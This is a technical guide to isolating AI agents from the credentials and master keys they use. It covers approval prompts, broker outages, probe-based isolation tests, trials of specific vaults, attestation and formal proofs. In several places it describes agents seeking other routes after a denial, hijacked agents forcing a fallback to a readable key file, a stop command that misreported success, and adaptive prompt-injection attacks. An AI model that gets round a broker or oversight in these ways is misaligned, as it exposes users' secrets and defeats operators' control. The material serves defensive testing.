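svault-ai's *Daemon* describes a typical compromise for one user's computer. The background process keeps a vault's key in memory after the user types the passphrase, and drops it after 15 minutes without a request or after eight hours in any case. If the user unlocks the vault at 6 p.m. for an agent that starts at 10 p.m., the agent will find it locked. An agent that starts immediately and keeps reading secrets can work until 2 a.m. The user can lengthen both periods, but then the key stays in memory for longer.

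Some people avoid the problem by storing the passphrase where a script can find it. *AI Agents Still Need Passwords* describes a software engineer who connected Claude Code to a Bitwarden vault that had to be unlocked by hand at every restart. To remove the manual step, the engineer put the vault's master password in the macOS Keychain and wrote a script to fetch it. But an agent with a shell could probably run the same command and unlock the entire vault.

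The places to keep this first secret differ in how easily other software can read it, how much one theft exposes and whether agents can run unattended:

| What unlocks the store | Can code running as the same user read it unnoticed? | What one theft opens | Unattended agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a plain file | Yes | Everything the key unlocks | Yes |
| Operating system's keychain | Often, while the user is logged in | The items in the keychain | Yes, while it is unlocked |
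| Password manager that asks for approval | Not without an approval or an open session | Possibly the whole account | No |
| Password manager with a separate vault for agents | Not without an approval or an open session | That vault | No |
| Service account's token | Yes, if the token is in a readable file | The vaults the account can open | Yes |
| Cloud identity of the broker's own machine | Yes on that machine, unless the operator blocks it | Whatever the identity may decrypt | Yes |

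A broker on its own machine with a cloud identity is usually the best choice for overnight work, because nobody has to type anything and the agent has no access to the machine. On a laptop, a separate vault with only the agent's credentials is a good compromise. It still needs a person, but a mistaken approval doesn't expose that person's other passwords.

svault-ai also asks for the passphrase whenever someone adds, lists or removes a secret, even while the vault is unlocked. Those tasks are rare enough that the interruption seems worth it.

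### How often a person has to approve

Approvals can take more time than all the machinery combined. If a person spent five seconds approving each of 200 calls, a task the agent could otherwise finish in ten minutes would need almost 17 minutes of that person's attention. Approving each of five credentials once instead would take 25 seconds. Someone who supervises 20 such tasks a day would see 100 prompts instead of 4,000.

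Tools that require approval often don't offer that choice. The software engineer who tried Bitwarden also tested 1Password's command-line tool, which required a fingerprint every time it fetched a secret. That kept passwords out of Claude's context, but the engineer found the fingerprint requests could become tedious when an agent ran several commands.

No published user study seems to have tested a key broker for agents. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary permission prompts in coding tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give people enough information to judge the action. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code is in that file. The reports are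 strong evidence that people switch prompts off, but they don't show how often doing so causes harm, because nobody reports the sessions that went well.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers check requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leaves this for later studies to test. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a different style of permission request on 16 people, too few to establish how a whole company would behave.

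All this supports saving prompts for the most harmful actions. When the broker refuses a request, it should also tell the agent that no other route is permitted. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for alternatives after a denial, and an agent that can't get a token from the broker may search the developer's files for one.

### Tools that stop working

CapSeal's broker runs SSH commands itself, so developers can't use SSH agent forwarding, for example to copy a private repository onto a server using the login keys on their laptop. One alternative is to give the server a key that can only read that repository, but the server then holds a credential of its own.

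Proxies that intercept encrypted traffic break a different set of programs. Some programs accept only one certificate for a service, a practice called pinning, and will reject the proxy's. Others ignore the operating system's list of trusted certificates and need separate configuration. If the operator lets a program bypass the proxy, the program needs its own token, which should grant only the access it requires.

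Web proxies also can't add passwords to connections that don't use HTTP. *AI Agents Still Need Passwords* mentions PostgreSQL databases and SMTP mail servers, which agents may need to log in to. The broker needs separate code for each, or the agent will end up with the password.

Even ordinary web services differ in where they require credentials. Kenney and colleagues tested a connection to an economic data service that requires its API key in the web address. The vault put the key in a header instead, so the request failed. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work. An operator should test every connection with a real request before removing the old credential.

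Virtual machines bring compatibility problems too. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and the project's own product, SideKernel, each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. The tests covered only selected tasks, and some of the lower-scoring products were built for other uses. Still, a few of developers' usual tools will probably fail in any of the five sandboxes.

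These failures matter for security because people under pressure tend to get around them by copying a password into a file. Kenney and colleagues report that GitGuardian counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024, up 25% on the year before. The count doesn't include people's reasons for putting them there, and some may have been inactive. But it shows how common the habit already is, even before a broker gives people another reason for it.

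A team can avoid some of this work by using a platform with a built-in broker. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that now add credentials outside the agent's sandbox.

### When the broker is down

Every call that needs a credential fails when the broker stops. If the broker, the grant issuer and the key service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three will be working at once about 99.7% of the time. Agents will then lose access for roughly 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if they needed only the broker.

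CapSeal refuses requests when its outside policy engine doesn't respond. This is the safer choice, since an attacker could otherwise disable the engine to get requests approved. But operators who can't tolerate the interruptions need a second policy engine and a second broker. Each extra broker is another machine that can decrypt credentials, so it needs the same protection as the first.

svault-ai takes the more convenient approach. If its background process isn't running, commands fall back to a key file on disk, which an agent running as the same user can read. The user may not notice that anything has changed, and a hijacked agent could probably force the switch by stopping the process and waiting for the user to unlock the vault again.

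An outage can also leave an action half-finished. Suppose the broker sends a payment request and crashes before it returns the answer. The agent sees an error and may try again, which could pay the supplier twice. If the service can recognise duplicates, the broker should give each such request a number that stays the same on every retry. If it can't, the broker should ask a person to check what happened before anyone repeats the request.

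## Test the separation and judge how far to trust it

A broker can work normally while its master key is in a log that the agent can read, so ordinary use won't reveal the leak. A reviewer has to look for the key from inside the agent process, where an attacker would start.

### Set up the test

The reviewer runs the test on a copy of the system that has the same user accounts, containers and network rules but none of the real secrets, and adds two harmless markers. One is a master key generated for the test, which encrypts a small store of dummy credentials. The other is one of those credentials, a random token that works only on a small web server the reviewer runs.

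With markers, the reviewer knows exactly which bytes to look for. Kenney and colleagues instead searched for strings that resemble common tokens, and acknowledge that this can miss unfamiliar formats. The reviewer should also search for each marker in hexadecimal and base64, two common ways of writing bytes as text. The search should run on another machine, over copies of what the agent could read, so that the search program doesn't put the marker into the agent's memory.

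If a key service holds the master key, the reviewer can't know the key's bytes. The reviewer then has to test whether the agent can get the service to decrypt anything, using the dummy credential as the main marker.

A script should run the probes under the agent's user identity and be started the way the agent starts its own commands. Asking the model to run them is less reliable. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents with both scripts and a real model. Under all three, a process could read secrets in the environment of another process with the same user. But when asked to read such a secret, Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time before printing it, so a reviewer who looked only at the printed answer would have missed the leak.

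In another test, a scripted command reached an internal server under all three agents, but the model in Claude Code never tried to reach it. Li and colleagues therefore count an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent attempted it.

### Run the probes

The reviewer should write down the expected result of each probe before starting. The last column of the table lists a control, which must succeed for the probe's result to mean anything.

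| Where to look | What the script tries | Expected result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Read its own variables, its parent's and the broker's | No marker, and the kernel refuses access to the broker's | The search finds a decoy planted in the script's own environment |
| Files | Read every file it can open, including settings, shell histories, crash dumps and backups | No marker | The search finds a decoy planted in a readable file |
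| Process memory | Attach to the broker and open its memory file | The kernel refuses both | An administrator finds a marker in the broker's memory |
| Cloud identity | Contact the local addresses that issue cloud credentials | No credential | The broker's machine can get one, if the design uses this method |
| Unrelated destinations | Ask the broker to use the dummy credential at a second test server | A refusal, or a request without the credential | The approved server receives the credential |
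| Redirects | Call the approved server, which redirects to the second one | The second server never receives the credential | The approved server's log shows that it sent the redirect |
| Broker's replies | Ask for the master key, another user's record and an invalid action | A short, fixed error each time | A permitted request works |
| Shutdown | Repeat a permitted call after an operator revokes the agent's access | A refusal | The same call worked just before |

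The cloud identity probe can return a live credential if the boundary fails, so the script should record only whether it received one.

An operator should also check that stopping a task ends its processes. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's stop command reported success while the process kept running.

After the probes, the reviewer should search the agent's transcript and all the logs for both markers. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) analysed 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, partly by running them with mock credentials. They found security issues in 520. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent software passes a program's printed output to the model. The study concerned API credentials, but a debugging line can expose a master key in the same way.

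A short version of the test can run automatically. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments for testing agents, checks the boundary under the agent's identity before each run and invalidates the run if the isolation check fails. An operator could apply the same rule in production by refusing to start an agent that can read the broker's memory.

### Why a refusal needs a matching success

If the broker crashes at start-up and nobody notices, the script will find no key in memory, no credential in the environment and no token at the wrong server, just as it would with a secure system. A sandbox with no network connection would also pass every test for credentials sent to the wrong place.

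The authorised call rules out these explanations. If the approved server receives the dummy credential, the broker was running, it could decrypt the store and the network worked. The clean results elsewhere are then some evidence about the boundary. Without that call, a test cannot show whether the agent can use a credential without being able to read it.

The authorised call doesn't show that the memory probe works. The script may have failed to read the broker's memory because a debugging tool was missing. To check, the reviewer can run the test broker under the agent's user, with its other protections off. The script should then find the marker. If it doesn't, the earlier refusal isn't good evidence that the separation works.

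### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues used such controls when they tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They made two runs inside the product's sandbox, each with access to one connection, and set a yes-or-no expectation for each probe in advance.

The first run used a connection to FRED, the economic data service. The script looked for credentials in the environment and in files, tried Amazon's and Google's cloud identity addresses, and called several unrelated services. Some were echo services, which send back whatever they receive and so reveal any credential sent with a request. The second run used a connection to GitHub, repeated some of the checks, and added the positive control, an authenticated request for the account's details.

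All 16 probes had the expected outcome. GitHub accepted the authenticated request, and the echo services returned no login header. OpenAI's interface, which Kenney and colleagues used as an unrelated destination, replied both times that the request had no authentication. The two cloud identity addresses didn't respond within six seconds. They treat this as evidence about that run rather than proof of isolation.

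The misconfigured connection, to FRED, disclosed nothing but didn't work. The researchers scored security separately from whether a connection worked, so this failure doesn't contradict the 16 passes. But it means the first run never showed that the vault could deliver a working credential anywhere, so that run's results at the echo services are less convincing than the GitHub run's.

Kenney and colleagues list many things they didn't test:

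- redirects, including chains of them;
- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine that an approved name points to;
- theft of a token while the vault is renewing it;
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over;
- many requests at once, or the same probe repeated.

The researchers also didn't verify the product's encryption, key management or separation between customers, and they didn't try to read another process's memory. Their experiments are therefore decent evidence that this product kept two API credentials out of the places they checked, but they provide almost no evidence about its master key. An independent team should repeat the experiments, since the company has an interest in the result.

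### CapSeal's security trials

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. For both HTTP and SSH, scripts with fixed prompts tried a legitimate request, a request to reveal the credential, and a request to use it outside its permitted scope.

| Outcome | Protocol | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential appeared in the agent's output | HTTP | 1.000 | 0.000 |
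| Credential appeared in the agent's output | SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use succeeded | HTTP and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate request succeeded | HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the HTTP leakage result shows a security benefit. The baselines revealed the API key every time, and CapSeal never did. This is roughly as expected, since an agent can't print a key it doesn't have, but it's a useful check that the prototype works as designed.

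The other two security comparisons couldn't show a benefit because the baselines never failed. Perhaps the scripts never produced an attack that would have worked without a broker. A better trial would first find an out-of-scope request that succeeds against a baseline, then send the same request through CapSeal. Until someone does that, the limits on hosts, paths and commands are a sensible design with little experimental support.

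The trials also covered only the agent's output. They didn't include a search of the agent's memory or an attempt to steal the key that protects CapSeal's own store.

### What an interval of 0 to 3.7% means

Jin and colleagues report an unauthorised use rate of zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7%. They used the Wilson method, which gives an upper limit of z²/(n + z²) when there are no failures in n trials, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. They don't state the number of trials, but the interval fits 100, since 3.84/103.84 is 0.037.

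Even for ordinary, random failures, this limit is not very reassuring. At 200 calls per task, a 3.7% failure rate would mean about seven failures per task. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 384,000 trials without a failure.

The interval is also valid only if future requests resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker will try to send ones that don't. Suppose a broker checks paths correctly unless one contains an unusual character. A test of a hundred ordinary requests would show no failures and give the same interval of 0 to 3.7%, but an attacker who discovered the character could get through every time. Repeating the same prompts a million times would shrink the interval without finding the flaw.

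Research on prompt injection shows how large this gap can be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and most failed more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

Those defences try to protect a model, while a broker uses ordinary code, which should be harder to manipulate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. In its tests, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But that result is for one automated attacker, and it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that runs its own code and sends the secret out by a route the filter doesn't check.

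### Code review and penetration testing

A code review can find flaws that no probe triggers. It covers only the code that the reviewers read, and its findings may not apply if the program the company runs was built from different code or uses different settings. The broker should be small enough for someone to read all the parts that handle keys.

*Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes a review at TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company. An AI agent had written an extension that let Infisical's Agent Vault read secrets from HashiCorp's store. Bhinder wrote the acceptance criteria before the agent started and required a working demonstration after every meaningful change. Each demonstration sent a credential through the proxy, replaced it in the store and confirmed that the new one arrived.

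After the extension passed its demonstration, other AI agents reviewed it with instructions to assume it was wrong. They found a database error that would have stopped the service from starting. They also found that the broker never checked its own login token at start-up, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. The demonstration had missed both problems, though this is the company's own account. AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, so a human from outside the team should review a system that stores 100,000 credentials.

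In a penetration test, skilled people try to break in, adapting as a real attacker would. If they succeed, they have found a real flaw, but failure shows only that these testers didn't find a way in within the time and rules they were given. The testers should start with a shell under the agent's identity, because a hijacked agent would have one. If they start from the chat window, they may spend all their time on prompt injection and never reach the broker.

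The owner should give testers the marker master key as a target and have them cover cases that simple probes tend to miss. Kenney and colleagues suggest redirects, retries, error messages, poisoned tool descriptions and work handed from one agent to another. Testers should also retest after each repair, as n8n's experience with its expression filter shows.

### Certified hardware and software modules

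Companies that sell key storage often advertise a FIPS 140-3 certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and performs encryption. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a module that passes has met requirements at one of four levels in areas such as authentication, physical security and self-tests.

NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that the certificate applies to particular versions of a module and, where relevant, to the environment in which the module runs. A product that contains a certified module isn't certified as a whole, though buyers may assume it is. The standard also doesn't assess a module's supply chain.

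A certificate can cover a software module, so it doesn't prove that the key is in special hardware. One of the newest entries on NIST's public list in November 2026 was a software module from OpenSSL. A reviewer should look up the certificate number, compare the version with the one in use, and check the module's type and level.

The certificate's date also matters, because certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, a page from Entrust, which sells such modules. NIST says US federal agencies shouldn't use modules on that list in new systems, though they may decide to keep them in existing ones. Revocation is a separate status, and it means that the validation no longer counts.

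Certification also doesn't cover who may use the key, so it doesn't stop a hijacked broker that has free access to the module.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is the name for the signed statement of which code an enclave or a protected virtual machine is running. A system could use it to protect a master key like this:

1. The component that controls the key sends the broker's machine a fresh random number.
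2. The machine's processor or trusted firmware signs a report containing that number and a hash of the software loaded at start-up.
3. The component checks the signature, the number and the hash.
4. If all three are correct, it releases the master key to the broker over a protected connection.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. A reviewer can test the arrangement by changing one byte of the broker's program. The component should then refuse to release the key.

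*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, states the main limit: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A broker with a bug that reveals the master key will pass the check every time. The hash covers the software at start-up, so the check also won't detect an attacker who takes over the broker later.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation and puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and its credentials in another. The agent can't read the credentials even if it takes over its own machine's kernel. But the design assumes that the processor, its firmware and all the software in the second virtual machine, including that machine's kernel, are sound. It also doesn't address physical attacks or misuse of services that the agent is allowed to call.

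Physical attacks have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025 in which attackers placed a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Such attacks need physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers reasonable protection. In a cloud, that means trusting the provider's staff with the hardware, even if the design doesn't trust the provider's software.

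The signatures can also fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret could presumably forge an attestation report identifying a malicious broker as the approved one.

### Formal proof of isolation

A formal proof is the only one of these methods that covers every possible input instead of a sample. Engineers describe the program and its required behaviour mathematically, then use software to check that the program always behaves that way. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker cannot find an input that makes the program behave otherwise.

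The best-known example for this purpose is seL4, a small operating system kernel. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre whose staff developed seL4, proved that when the kernel is configured correctly, one program can't learn another's data through any channel included in the proof's model. The proof covered the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code.

Its conditions were that devices couldn't write directly to memory or interrupt programs, and that nobody could change the communication channels between the separated programs. Those restrictions would be awkward for a broker that needs an ordinary network card.

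seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the proofs take for granted:

- the hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it;
- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state;
- devices that can access memory directly are absent or behave properly.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, so it doesn't rule out the processor attacks that weaken other boundaries. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing channels and support for several processor cores as work in progress. The seL4 project also says that some proofs apply only to certain platforms and configurations.

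Even a complete proof of the kernel would not cover the broker running on it. A broker that returns the master key to anyone who asks would leak it even if the kernel worked correctly. Most agents also need Linux, which would have to run in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The extra work might be worthwhile for a small, single-purpose key-holding device. For most companies, a separate host, a code review and a good penetration test are probably a better use of the money.

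### Accept or reject the design

A reviewer should accept a design only if the answer to every question is yes:

1. Did every probe give its expected result, and did every control succeed?
2. Does the agent run under a different user identity from whatever holds the master key, and is the boundary strong enough for the number of credentials in the store?
3. Is the agent unable to call the key service or obtain the broker's cloud identity?
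4. Does the broker refuse to return the master key or unwrap a data key that the agent supplies?
5. Does the broker limit each agent to certain users, destinations and actions, and cap the number of different credentials per task?
6. Can an operator cut off one agent within a known time, and has someone tried it?
7. Has the owner removed old copies of the master key from files, environment variables and backups?
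8. Has someone who didn't build the broker reviewed the code that handles keys?
9. Do any certificates and attestation checks match the versions that are running?
10. Has the owner written down what the design still trusts, including administrators, update systems and hardware?

A "no" to question 2, 3 or 4 usually means the design needs to change. If a control failed, the reviewer should repair the test and run it again before judging the design. If the store holds many customers' credentials, the reviewer should also require an outside penetration test.

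### When to test again

A result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The reviewer should repeat the relevant probes after any of these changes:

- The agent gains a shell, a code interpreter, a package installer or a new tool.
- Someone changes user accounts, file permissions, shared folders, container settings or network rules.
- The broker gets new code, a new library, a new connection or a new kind of operation.
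- The owner replaces the master key, moves it or changes who may use it.
- The kernel, hypervisor or processor firmware changes, or researchers publish an attack on one of them.
- An agent does something that the boundary should have prevented.
- A more capable model becomes available, to the company or to attackers.

The last change matters even if the company keeps its old model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models were less resistant to injection when the attacking model was more capable. A stronger model doesn't change how the kernel handles a simple request to read the broker's memory, so probes of that kind can wait for the next scheduled test. The penetration test should come first, with testers using the new model to help look for flaws in the broker's interface.
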